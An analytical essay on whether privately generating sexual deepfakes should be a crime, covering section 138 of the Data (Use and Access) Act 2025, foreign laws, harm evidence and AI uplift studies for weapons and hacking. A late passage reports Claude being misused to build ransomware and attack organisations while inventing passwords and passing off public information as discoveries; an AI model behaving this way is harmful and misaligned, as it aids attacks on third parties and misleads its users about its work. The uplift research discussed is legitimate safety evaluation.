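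The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), a summary of its final report, recommended making it a crime to take or share an intimate image without consent, whatever the motive. The ban on sharing would cover deepfakes and "nudified" photographs. However, the Commission did not want to punish people who only made such images. Some people it consulted said that making them might be common and could hurt victims much as other abuse does, but the Commission concluded that most of the harm comes when somebody shares the image or threatens to.

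According to *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse* (Allen, 2022), the Commission accepted that making a deepfake violates the subject's sexual autonomy, but thought the harm was not serious enough for the criminal law. In its view, a woman who does not know about the image suffers little or no harm, so punishing the maker would interfere too much with his freedom of expression. It treated secretly taking a real photograph differently, because that violates her privacy more tangibly and violates her autonomy whether or not she finds out.

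Allen sees a contradiction because the Commission also recommended that prosecutors should not have to prove harm in each case, which Allen takes to imply that the wrong lies in the act. That doesn't quite follow, since a legislature can ban drink-driving because it often kills people, without requiring proof that each drunk driver hit someone.

The comparison with secret photography is a bigger problem for the Commission. If a man photographs Anna through her bathroom window and keeps the picture to himself, she knows no more about it than about Tom's deepfake. Yet the Commission would punish the photographer and not Tom. The best defence of that distinction is probably that the photographer has seen Anna's real body, which she kept private, while Tom has seen only a model's prediction of it.

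The Commission also decided against an offence of possessing intimate images of adults. People forget where their devices have stored images, so they could commit the offence by accident, and the Commission thought the police could not realistically act on so many cases.

### How Parliament changed its mind

At first Parliament followed this advice. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share an intimate image without consent, including a deepfake, or to threaten to share one. The maximum sentence is higher if the sharer wanted to humiliate or distress the victim, or acted for sexual gratification. Tom would commit this offence by sending the picture to Ben. But people could still legally make sexual deepfakes of their friends and relatives for their own gratification, as Ward (2025) pointed out in *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

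In April 2024 the Conservative government proposed making it an offence to create sexual deepfakes, but the bill fell when the government called an election. Baroness Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, then introduced her own bill to criminalise creating sexual deepfakes or asking someone else to make them. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, became the best-known academic advocate of the creation offence. In a briefing for Owen's bill, *Criminalising the Creation and Solicitation of Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (McGlynn, 2024), she argued that leaving this conduct unpunished risked making it seem normal.

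The new Labour government announced its own version in January 2025. It would have applied only to people who acted for sexual gratification or to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, and it did not cover requests. Ward warned that defendants could claim they made the picture as a hobby or as art, which prosecutors would struggle to disprove. The government agreed to cover requests and then dropped the motive requirement, and the final offence depends on consent alone.

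The law received royal assent in June 2025, but ministers still had to bring it into force. A month later they said only that this would happen "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2025). Grok then generated large numbers of sexualised images, and the controversy prompted the government to act, according to *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiggin.

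The biggest change since 2022 was in how many people could make these images. The Law Commission already knew of one website that digitally undressed women and received 38 million hits in eight months of 2021. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, cite a later count of 24 million unique visitors to 34 such sites in one month of 2023. Those numbers are a good reason to act against the sites, but they do less to answer the Commission's point about a woman who never finds out about the image.

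### What section 138 forbids

Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* created two offences, one of creating a "purported intimate image" of an adult and one of requesting it. To convict someone of creating one, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intentionally created an image that appears to be a photograph or film of another adult in an intimate state, that the person shown did not consent, and that the defendant did not reasonably believe they had. Prosecutors do not have to prove why the defendant made the image, that it hurt the person shown, or that anyone else saw it.

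An explicit pencil sketch of Anna would not count, because it does not look like a photograph. Cropping or brightening a nude photograph she had sent him would not count either, because the section exempts edits that reveal nothing intimate beyond what the original showed. If Anna looked under 18 in the picture, the much older laws on indecent images of children would apply instead.

Tom would commit the request offence by posting Anna's photograph on a forum and inviting anyone to make a nude version of it, or by accepting someone's offer to make one. The offence applies whether or not anyone produces the picture, and wherever in the world they are. Without it, he could have avoided the law by paying a stranger abroad to make the picture.

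The section does not define "creates". A court would probably treat the person who typed the prompt as the creator, even on a hosted service, since he chose the subject and asked for the result. It is less clear that the company "intentionally" creates a picture of Anna when its model responds automatically to his prompt.

A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that he had a reasonable excuse. The Act gives no examples, though a researcher testing a deepfake detector might try this defence. The defendant's burden is heavier than under section 58 of the Terrorism Act, where the prosecution must disprove the excuse. The government must publish a review of the defence within two years of the law taking effect.

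Only magistrates can try these offences, and the maximum sentence is six months in prison, a fine or both. A court can also take away the phone or computer that holds the image. Prosecutors must bring a case within six months of having enough evidence and within three years of the offence.

Section 138 does not punish keeping the picture. If Tom makes it and nobody finds out for three years, he can no longer be prosecuted for creating it, even if he still has it. If Tom sends Ben a copy that Ben didn't ask for, Ben commits no offence under the section by saving it.

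### What other countries punish

Fedorczyk notes in *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes* that scholars and legislators disagree on whether creating a sexual deepfake should be a crime. Laws differ as a result.

| Place | Is making a sexual deepfake of an adult a crime if nobody shares it? | Scope and limits |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Yes, since 2026 | Covers requests but not possession |
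| Netherlands | Yes, under a general law on making sexual images | Covers possession; up to one year in prison |
| Victoria, Australia | Yes, under a 2022 amendment | Does not cover requests |
| Texas (2023 law) | Sometimes | Covers videos made with intent to deceive |
| South Korea | Yes, since 2024 | Covers buying, possessing and viewing |
| EU minimum standard | No | Requires that the material reach the public |
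| Italy | No, under a 2025 law | Covers only shared material that could pass as genuine and causes "unjust harm" |
| United States (federal law) | No | Requires publication |

The creation offence in the Texas law may not cover a man who makes a deepfake purely for himself, because the law defines a deepfake as a video made "with intent to deceive" and he isn't trying to deceive anybody. McGlynn and Toparlak also point out that the law did not expressly cover still images, which nudification tools usually produce.

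The Netherlands had no special law on deepfakes, so in 2023 an Amsterdam court applied an existing ban on making sexual images of people without their consent. It sentenced a man to 180 hours of community service for a deepfake video. Because he had also distributed the video, the case gives little indication of how Dutch courts would treat someone like Tom.

South Korea has gone furthest in criminalizing private conduct involving sexual deepfakes. After students discovered that chat groups on the messaging app Telegram were trading deepfakes of them, the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or view sexual deepfakes, with up to three years in prison. Making one can now bring up to seven years, and the law no longer requires that the maker intended to distribute it.

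The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states, at a minimum, to punish people who produce or alter sexual material and then make it accessible to the public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Ward notes that a deepfake counts only if the person depicted appears to be engaged in sexual activity, so the minimum would not cover a plain nude like Tom's, even if he published it.

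The US federal offence, part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, applies to people who knowingly publish a deepfake online. If it depicts an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. Australia's 2024 federal law also criminalises sharing, and sets a higher maximum sentence if the person who shared the material had made it too.

### The argument for punishing creation

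In *The 'new voyeurism'* (2025), McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak of the University of Lucerne argue that the wrong is complete before anyone shares the picture, because the maker decides how a woman appears sexually and she has no say in it. They compare this with spying on somebody undressing, which most countries punish whether or not the voyeur shares what he recorded.

The comparison works well against the Law Commission because it shows that English law already punishes sexual intrusions that the victim may never discover. It is weaker as a general argument because a deepfake reveals nothing about the woman's real body. Supporters have to argue that controlling one's sexual image matters even when nothing private is revealed. Many people seem to believe this. McGlynn and Toparlak quote one victim who felt that looking at the once-treasured photographs used to make a deepfake was now like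 looking at "the picture of an assault".

McGlynn and Toparlak also argue that creating sexual deepfakes makes all women less free. They say that any man with a woman's photograph can now make a deepfake of her and release it later, so women live with a permanent threat and some withdraw from public life online. The fear comes from knowing that men can do this, whether or not a deepfake of them exists, so a creation offence would ease it only if women believed that it stopped people.

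Another argument, made by McGlynn and Toparlak, is that if making these pictures is legal, people will conclude that it is acceptable, and schools will find it harder to teach that it is wrong. Fedorczyk adds that a conviction gives victims official recognition. Neither benefit requires the police to catch many people, but both are hard to measure. A law that everyone knows the police can't enforce may also lead people to think that making the pictures is acceptable.

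The effect on companies is easier to observe. British and EU rules for online platforms both depend on the idea of "illegal content". Once making a sexual deepfake is a crime, a website that exists to make them can hardly claim a lawful purpose, and search engines, advertisers and payment firms find it harder to justify dealing with it. McGlynn and Toparlak report that the largest deepfake website and a nudification app both blocked UK visitors after the British government announced its first proposal, before Parliament had passed anything. Sharing deepfakes had recently become a crime in the UK, which may also have contributed. This effect on companies is still the best practical argument for the offence, because it makes deepfakes harder to create for thousands of potential makers without anyone searching their phones, although it would not stop Tom from running the model on his own laptop.

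### The pervert's dilemma

If Tom had only imagined Anna naked, hardly anyone would want to punish him. In *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (2020), the philosopher Carl Öhman asked why a private deepfake should be any different. Most people believe that making a sexual deepfake of someone without consent is wrong, but that a private sexual fantasy about the same person usually isn't. Yet if the maker never shows the deepfake to anyone, it is hard to name a morally important difference between the two, since neither involves consent and both exist for one person's pleasure.

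Öhman argues that consuming a sexual deepfake seems morally no different from fantasising only when each act is viewed in isolation. Deepfakes are also a social practice in which men overwhelmingly use images of women. Öhman holds that this practice helps to degrade women as a group, so consuming deepfakes is wrong in a way that fantasising is not. McGlynn and Toparlak similarly reject the picture of the maker as an isolated man with a fantasy.

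This answer may solve the moral puzzle, but it is an awkward basis for a criminal offence. It explains why the practice is wrong, but not how Tom wronged Anna, and a picture that nobody else ever sees contributes very little to how society treats women. It would contribute more if Tom had paid a nudification site to make it or swapped tips on a forum. The answer also does little to explain what is wrong with making a deepfake of a male colleague.

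Later philosophers have looked for a wrong done to the individual. Adrienne de Ruiter, in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), argues that the wrong is portraying people in ways they would object to. That could apply to Tom's picture even if he never shared it. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins, in *Deepfake Pornography and the Ethics of Non-Veridical Representations* (2023), argue that distributing a deepfake is wrong in itself because it tampers with the victim's social identity, meaning how other people know her. Nobody's view of Anna changes while the picture stays on Tom's phone. Story and Jenkins conclude that private creation is worrying but may not be wrong in itself.

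McGlynn and Toparlak reply more simply that a file, unlike a fantasy, can get out through malice, accident or hacking. They think this separates a deepfake even from a drawing. A drawing can also leak, but nobody would mistake it for a photograph of Anna. Section 138 makes the same distinction, covering only images that look like photographs or film.

The leak argument is about risk, so it has less force against a man who deletes the picture after a minute. But exempting careful makers would be as unworkable as exempting careful owners from a gun law, because most people would think they qualified. The exemption would also protect very little of value. Without it, Tom could still imagine, draw or write whatever he likes, and he could generate realistic pictures of people who do not exist. He would lose only the use of Anna's likeness. Even someone who doubts that a secret deepfake wrongs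 her could therefore accept a ban, if enforcing it were not too burdensome.

### Police, teenagers and deterrence

McGlynn and Toparlak accept that the police will become involved only if the picture comes to light, for instance because the maker tells the victim or somebody hacks his account. They reply that many criminal laws are hard to enforce and that this one also has a symbolic purpose. Both points are fair, but the people convicted will still mostly be those who boasted, made threats or whose phones the police were already searching. The first two groups have come close to committing crimes that existed before section 138.

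The modest penalty limits police powers to search. In England, an ordinary warrant to search a home for evidence requires a suspected offence serious enough for a jury trial, and creating a sexual deepfake is not one. Police who suspected Tom of making one picture of Anna therefore could not normally search his flat. If Parliament raised the maximum sentence to match South Korea's, they could probably get a warrant.

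Teenagers make many of these images, and opponents worry about giving them criminal records. According to South Korean police figures, about 80% of the roughly 680 people caught for deepfake sex crimes in 2024 were teenagers, though these cases included sharing. McGlynn and Toparlak answer that most countries tell prosecutors to prefer education and warnings for young people, but this depends on officials using their discretion well. In England, the new offence in section 138 matters less when a 15-year-old makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate than when he makes one of a teacher, because making one of a classmate already breaks the much harsher laws on images of children.

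There is little evidence on whether a creation offence deters anyone. McGlynn and Toparlak cite a survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American campaign group, in which most people who admitted to image-based abuse said that criminal penalties would have been the best deterrent. The survey dates from 2017, before deepfakes were widely known. People who share a picture also have more reason to fear discovery than people who keep it.

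In her Durham University article *Deepfake porn* (2024), McGlynn concedes that criminal justice is not the only solution to sexual violence, or even the main one, because police and courts so often fail. She still wants victims to have the option of going to the police.

### Narrower rules

A legislature that finds section 138 too broad could punish creation only when the maker intended to share the image. This would avoid the pervert's dilemma, since a man with a purely private fantasy would commit no crime. But it would add little to a ban on sharing. Tom had no plan to send the picture to anybody when he made it, so an intent rule would not cover him then. He changed his mind a week later, but by the time he messaged Ben the sharing offence would already apply. An intent rule would mainly help the police stop somebody who had drafted a post or advertised pictures for sale.

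Under the motive test that the British government first proposed, a man who makes a deepfake for his own sexual gratification would be guilty, even though his conduct is the closest to private fantasy, while one who makes it as a joke to show his friends might not be guilty until he shows it. A rule based on consent avoids this strange result by treating both alike, and a breach of it is easier to prove. If creation is to be a crime, a minor offence based on consent is better than a serious one that depends on proving the maker's motive.

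A civil claim doesn't give the person sued a criminal record. The DEFIANCE Act, as introduced in the US Congress in March 2024, would have let victims sue anyone who shared or solicited a sexual deepfake, or who produced or possessed one intending to disclose it. A civil case needs less proof than a prosecution, and the victim decides whether to bring it. But she has to pay for a lawyer, and a student like Tom may have no money to pay damages. McGlynn and Toparlak therefore want civil remedies alongside the criminal offence, including orders to delete the image. Anna may well want deletion most, and a court could order it without deciding whether Tom deserves punishment, but she can't ask for it until she learns that the picture exists.

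## What is the evidence that private generation causes harm?

Many people are hurt when they find out about sexual deepfakes of themselves. There is much less evidence about images that the maker keeps private, because most surveys ask victims about making and sharing together. Sexual images of imaginary children depict no one who could find out, so the main concern is whether making them changes how people treat real children. Researchers have not settled that question.

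A sexual image that somebody makes in private could lead to harm by four routes:

| Route to harm | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|
| Distress: the person in the image learns of it, or fears that it exists | Good for people who know about an image, but few studies separate images that stayed private |
| Leakage: the image gets out later | Good that it happens, very poor on how often |
| Behaviour: making images changes what the maker does to other people | Inconclusive for images of children, and very thin for deepfakes of adults |
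| Training data: the developer trained the tool on images of real abuse | Good that the images were there, weak that each new user adds to the harm |

### Distress to the person in the picture

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports the largest survey, a 2023 study of 16,693 adults in ten countries about sexual images of them. Eight per cent said that since they turned 18, somebody had digitally altered a picture to show them nude or in a sexual way. That figure includes ordinary photo editing. An earlier study cited in the paper put the figure for deepfakes at 1.2%.

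Umbach and her colleagues also asked about four other kinds of abuse: secretly taking sexual images, stealing them, sharing them and threatening to share them. Of the people who had experienced at least one of the five, 61.4% said it had harmed them, and a third said it had damaged their mental health. Because these figures combine all five kinds of abuse, and more than half of the victims had experienced at least two, they don't show how many people were harmed by an altered picture that was never shared.

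In written answers, a Dutch woman said the man had kept all the footage to himself, so she did not see a problem, and a young Mexican woman said that nothing had come out and no one knew. But a Polish woman was "terrified" that more people would see the material. About three-quarters of the written answers reported no impact, but the questionnaire had no box for "no impact", so people who felt that way had to write it in. Some of these images were probably real recordings, and a few comments cannot show how common each reaction is. The comments do suggest that an image can cause distress before it circulates, and that much of this distress is fear that it will be shared.

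People who argue for a creation offence sometimes rely on research about sharing. Ward writes that creating such images can have devastating effects, citing research that links sharing them to depression and anxiety in adolescents. That research is a good reason to punish Tom for sending the picture to Ben, but it provides little evidence that he caused harm during the week he kept it on his phone.

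Other studies measure disapproval. *Violation of my body* (Brigham, Wei and colleagues, 2024) asked 315 people in the United States how they would view someone making a deepfake of them without their consent. Most were strongly opposed, and they opposed sharing even more, especially if the deepfake was sexual. Some were more accepting of people who merely looked for such material. *Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021) studied which harms the public sees in deepfakes and concluded that the law should treat pornographic ones like real intimate images published without consent, not as defamation.

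These answers are relevant to whether making a deepfake is wrong, and a legislature may reasonably consider them, but they don't show that anyone was hurt. Brigham and her colleagues also had to tell people about the imaginary deepfake before asking how they felt, so the answers cannot show how a real one affects a woman who never learns of it.

Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,700 people in England and Wales for the police's chief scientific adviser. About a quarter accepted or felt neutral about viewing, making, sharing or selling a sexual deepfake of someone who had not consented. This figure also combines making with sharing.

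McGlynn and Toparlak describe a wider fear that any woman could be next, and cite a 2024 survey in which 91% of women thought deepfaking threatened women's safety. That fear is a real harm, but Tom's picture of Anna doesn't make her more afraid unless she hears about it.

### How often do private images get out?

If private images often leak, evidence that sharing causes harm also counts against private generation. The best available figure comes from Thorn's survey, in which about a quarter of the 24 makers had kept their images to themselves. With so few people, the true proportion could easily be anywhere from one in eight to one in two. The survey also recorded only what had happened by the time of the interview, so Tom would have counted as someone who kept his picture to himself if he had been interviewed in the first week.

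A leak is more likely if the maker wants an audience. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes a study in *Computers in Human Behavior* on why people commit such abuse. A joke usually needs an audience, so people with this motive probably share more than people who want a picture for private sexual use. The study also found that 18% of people had deliberately looked at sexual deepfakes, mostly out of curiosity, so a leaked picture will find viewers.

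Images can also leak without the maker sharing them. In 2025 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found an unprotected database, belonging to the AI image generator GenNomis, that anyone with the address could have opened. It held more than 95,000 records, including sexual images. Generating images on a personal device avoids that danger, but thieves and hackers can reach personal devices too. In Umbach's survey, 9.7% of adults said that somebody had stolen a nude or sexual image of them from their computer, phone or online account. Those files were stolen from the people pictured, and nobody knows whether people who generate images lose files as often.

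These findings show that leakage is a risk, but not how often it happens. A legislature would need that rate to judge how many victims a ban on private generation might spare. The rate probably differs a lot between a schoolboy who makes a picture to amuse his friends and an adult who tells nobody, so a single average would be a poor guide to either.

### What the 43.9% figure counts

Very little research has examined whether making deepfakes of adults leads people to treat them worse. McGlynn and Toparlak argue that the images help create a culture that encourages sexual violence, but this claim is about a whole society and would be hard to test on individual makers. Researchers have studied images of child abuse for much longer.

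In *Anderegg*, the Seventh Circuit made its own brief search of that research and found the results inconclusive. Its footnote, which Law.co reproduces, begins with the finding that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had "engaged in aggravating conduct". This figure does not show that nearly half of the people who look at such images go on to abuse a child.

The number comes from *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography* (2021) by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines. The Commission examined 1,340 people sentenced in 2019 for possessing, receiving or distributing images. It counted three kinds of conduct as aggravating: sexual contact with a victim, or an attempt at it; a sexual offence without contact, such as asking a child for pictures; and an earlier offence involving images. A man whom police had caught twice with images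 therefore counted even if he had never approached a child.

As well as convictions, the Commission counted allegations in court reports and sexual chats with undercover police officers posing as children. By this broad measure, 29.3% of all 1,340 offenders had committed or attempted a contact offence against a child, while 11.1% had a conviction for one. Neither figure shows that the images caused the abuse.

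Timing is part of the problem, because the aggravating conduct took place before or during the image offence. A man who abused a child in 1995 and downloaded his first picture in 2015 would count. There is also no comparison group, such as men with the same sexual interests who had never looked at such images. A sexual interest in children could lead a man both to collect pictures and to commit abuse, in which case taking away the pictures would not remove the cause of the abuse.

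The group is also unusual because it includes only people whom federal authorities caught and prosecuted. Police sometimes find a man's images because they are already investigating him for abuse. Between 2010 and 2019, the rate of aggravating conduct among possession offenders rose from 29.8% to 43.9%. Viewers may have become more dangerous, prosecutors may have concentrated on the worst cases, or investigators may have become better at finding old allegations.

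In earlier studies listed in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2012 report, the share of image offenders who had also committed contact offences varied greatly with the group studied. In a Swiss study of 231 men, 1% had a conviction for a contact offence. In a treatment programme at an American federal prison, 85% of 155 men turned out to have committed one. Convictions miss most abuse, and men who enter a prison treatment programme are not typical of everyone who looks at such images.

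The 2021 report also followed 1,093 offenders for three years after their release from prison or the start of probation. Police rearrested 4.3% of them for a sexual offence, and 1.3% for one involving contact. This suggests that most viewers do not soon go on to abuse children. But the Commission warns that much abuse never comes to light. These offenders were also 45 years old on average when they left prison, and most remained under court supervision, which may have deterred some of them from reoffending.

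### Escalation and substitution

The 2012 report addresses cause more directly. It concludes that most research does not show that viewing abuse images causes people with no other risk factors to commit sexual offences. In one study it cites, a history of other antisocial behaviour explained much of the difference between men who only collected images and men who also abused children. In another study, some abusers had seen no pornography before their first offence.

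The Seventh Circuit quoted the report's general conclusion and its finding that, for low-risk offenders, how often they used pornography did not predict whether they would reoffend. The footnote leaves out the next sentence, which is about high-risk offenders. Those who used pornography more often, or whose pornography involved children or violence, reoffended more. Some researchers think that images can lead a man to offend if he already has several other risk factors. On the evidence in the 2012 report, that is more plausible than a general effect on all viewers, although high-risk men may also seek out more extreme material because they are closer to offending.

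A more recent study suggests escalation from viewing to contact. Tegan Insoll and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,546 people who were searching for abuse images on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. Forty-two per cent said that they had tried to contact children online after viewing such images. That order is consistent with escalation, but the respondents chose to take part, there was no comparison group, and the same sexual interest could explain both the viewing and the contact.

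The opposite theory, substitution, is that people use images instead of abusing children, or artificial images instead of real ones. Some offenders say they did the former. According to the 2012 report, this is unlikely for the vast majority, partly because research on other media has not supported the idea that viewing something relieves the urge to do it. A study of the Czech Republic by Milton Diamond and colleagues (2011) is more favourable to substitution. Reported child sexual abuse fell after the country legalised pornography in 1989, and possession of child pornography also remained legal for many years. But communism had just ended, and policing and people's willingness to report crimes were changing too.

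Research on childlike sex dolls may be a closer comparison with AI, since making the dolls involves no child. Craig Harper and Rebecca Lievesley (2022) compared 85 people who owned such dolls with 120 people who were attracted to children but did not own a doll. The owners reported less arousal at descriptions of abuse but expected more enjoyment from sex with a child. These results are mixed, and the owners may have differed from the others before they bought a doll.

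None of these studies tested people who generate images with AI. Generation could be a better substitute than older material because a user can have exactly the picture he wants without anyone photographing a child. It could also strengthen his interest more than viewing does, because he has to keep imagining and describing new scenes. Both accounts are plausible, and they may be true of different people.

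Artificial images might also replace real ones in the market, as the Supreme Court predicted in 2002. In the 2012 report, the typical offender got his images free through file-sharing, so price competition would not affect him much. Some people abuse children to make new images to trade for others, and artificial images might replace those if other traders accepted them. But a man who generates images and shows them to nobody doesn't supply that trade, so he could reduce the demand for real images only by no longer looking for them himself. The Commission found no research on whether criminal punishment had affected the market since the arrival of the internet, and thought such research might be impossible.

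### Abuse images in training data

Some of the harm may occur during training, before anyone uses the model. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, searched LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. He found 3,226 entries he suspected were CSAM, and outside organisations confirmed many of them. The dataset's creators took it offline and released a cleaned version the following year.

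These images were records of real abuse, and every developer who downloaded them made new copies, which is the injury that worried the Supreme Court in *Ferber*. The evidence for that harm is strong, but it is less certain how much harm a user adds by running the finished model. The suspected images made up less than one in a million of the entries. Thiel also noted that a model can combine what it has learned separately about children and about adult sexual activity, so it might still produce virtual CSAM even if every abuse image were removed from its training data.

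The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes child sexual abuse images, has reported that offenders fine-tune open-weight models on pictures of known victims to make new images of them. Someone who generates images with such a model is using a record of a particular child's abuse. Even if he never shares the images, they show that child, so they are not virtual CSAM in the sense of depicting nobody real.

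Adult victims can face a similar problem. McGlynn and Toparlak describe a dataset for making sexual deepfakes that included images from pornography producers convicted of sex trafficking. In these cases, the training data connects private generation to a real victim, although another person using the finished model may not cause further abuse.

### How could a study separate making from sharing?

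To measure distress, researchers would have to ask how the victim found out about each image and whether anyone but the maker had seen it. They could then give a standard test for anxiety and depression to people who had discovered an unshared image, people whose images had circulated, and similar people who knew of no image of themselves. The main difficulty would be finding enough victims. If 1.2% of adults know of a sexual deepfake of themselves, a survey as large as Umbach's would include about 200 such victims, and perhaps only a few dozen whose images had stayed private. Researchers could find more through helplines, but these would mostly be people who had suffered badly enough to call.

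It is easier to measure how often privately generated images leak by tracking the images than by waiting for victims to come forward. If police seized the records of a nudification website, researchers working with them could take a random sample of its images and use hash matching to count how many later appeared on public sites. This would give a minimum rate, since it would miss images shared in private chats. Researchers could find some of those by surveying people who make these images anonymously, then surveying the same people a year later and asking those who had shared a picture why they changed their minds.

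Nobody could ethically test escalation by randomly assigning people to generate sexual images of children. A treatment programme could instead follow people who are attracted to children, record their other risk factors at the start, and ask every few months whether they had generated images, viewed real ones, shared anything or approached a child. Researchers could then compare each person's behaviour in periods when they generated images with periods when they did not. This would rule out explanations based on lasting differences between people, such as a history of violence, but not a temporary cause, such as losing a job, that made someone both generate more and behave worse. Participants would also need a convincing promise of confidentiality, which therapists in many places could not legally give.

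Making deepfakes of adults became a crime in England and Wales in February 2026, about two years after sharing them did. Researchers could use this as a natural experiment, comparing trends in sharing there with trends in a country that punished only sharing throughout. If sharing fell faster in England and Wales after the change, that would suggest that a ban on making deepfakes prevents some sharing that a ban on sharing alone does not. The researchers would need surveys that began before the change, because police figures would rise once victims could also report the making of deepfakes.

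## Which AI outputs do harm without being shared, and which need an audience?

Tom's picture can hurt Anna only if she or somebody else learns that it exists. If he had instead asked an AI model for a program that breaks into her email, he could have used it to harm her without showing it to anyone, so a law that punished only sharing would not cover him. But if he had a model write a false story about Anna stealing from her employer and left it on his laptop, nobody would think any worse of her.

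Outputs with no sexual content differ mainly in what has to happen before they hurt someone:

| Output | What turns it into harm? | Does anyone besides the user have to see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological or chemical weapon | The user makes the weapon and releases it | No |
| Attack code | The user runs it | No |
| A way to break widely used encryption | Somebody uses it to read or forge messages | No |
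| A false story about a real person | Other people read it and believe it | Yes |
| A fraudulent message | The victim receives it and believes it | Yes |
| A wrong chatbot answer about how to vote | The user acts on it | No, but many users may get the same answer |

### Help with biological and chemical weapons

Someone who asks a model for help with a biological weapon needs no audience to do harm, but still has to carry out the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps with such work in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use the leading models from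 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the safety filters switched off. The rest had only the internet.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did have a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped at all. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

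AI helped much more with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

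These two results are compatible. A model can explain a procedure, but a beginner still has to learn to do it by hand. In Hong's trial, the models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models should make fewer of these errors. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its figures are a poor guide to what a novice could do with the much stronger ones available at the end of 2026.

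For an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to plan imaginary chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group had only a search engine, and another had a model from the start. A third group planned with a search engine and revised their plans with the model on a second day, so the researchers could measure separately how much the model helped with writing a plan and with improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. They sometimes rated the model's help as equal to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. An earlier RAND experiment, with 15 teams and models from 2023, found no significant difference between biological attack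 plans made with and without a model.

Graders can't tell whether a written plan would work in a laboratory, and a trial with students can't show what a determined group could do in a year. The evidence therefore supports a modest effect on novices, larger for written plans than for laboratory work, and it comes from models that are already out of date. For weapons that can kill thousands, even a modest effect may justify acting early. A would-be attacker also has to obtain materials and equipment, which suppliers may notice, whereas nobody has a similar chance to notice Tom making a picture.

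### Attack code and hacking tools

A user with working attack code can run it against a stranger's computer from his bedroom, without a laboratory and without sharing the code. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that AI has made sophisticated hacking tools available to people who lack the long training professionals receive, which covers ethics and how to judge whether a tool does what its user intended.

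Some evidence comes from real crimes. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone in Britain had used its model Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and was selling it for between $400 and $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person could not have built the main components without AI. In November 2025 it reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, although it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery. These are a company's judgements about its own customers, made without a comparison group, and Anthropic could make them only because Claude is a hosted service.

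Companies also test models in isolation. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) defines the critical point as enabling a non-expert to find and exploit valuable weaknesses beyond what existing public tools allow. On a set of practical hacking challenges, this small Amazon model improved by 7.5% on an earlier one, mostly on the easy problems. This result doesn't measure what a non-expert could do with the model.

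European law already covers people who make hacking tools in private. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, has been joined by some 80 countries, including the United States. Article 6 requires them to criminalise producing, selling, obtaining or distributing a program designed mainly for hacking, if the person intends someone to use it for a computer crime. It also covers possession with the same intent, and it exempts authorised testing. Countries may opt out of nearly all of this, but they must still ban selling or distributing passwords and other access codes, so the only compulsory part of the article concerns sharing.

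Britain went well beyond that minimum. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence, with up to two years in prison, to make or adapt any "article", including a program or data, intending it to be used for hacking. Until 2015, a person who obtained a tool without making it broke this section only if he meant it to be supplied to others. Parliament then extended the offence to people who obtain a tool to use themselves. That change is useful for AI because a court no longer has to decide whether Tom made the program or obtained it from a company's model. He commits the offence either way if he intends to use it to break into Anna's email.

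Under Section 3A, making a tool is an offence only if the maker intends it to be used in a crime, but supplying one can be an offence even if the supplier only believes that such use is likely.

In England, making a sexual deepfake is an offence whatever the maker intended, but the law on making hacking programs takes intent into account. Security staff write attack code every day to find weaknesses before criminals do, and nobody has a comparable need for a sexual deepfake. A rule on hacking programs that ignored intent would make the security staff's work a crime.

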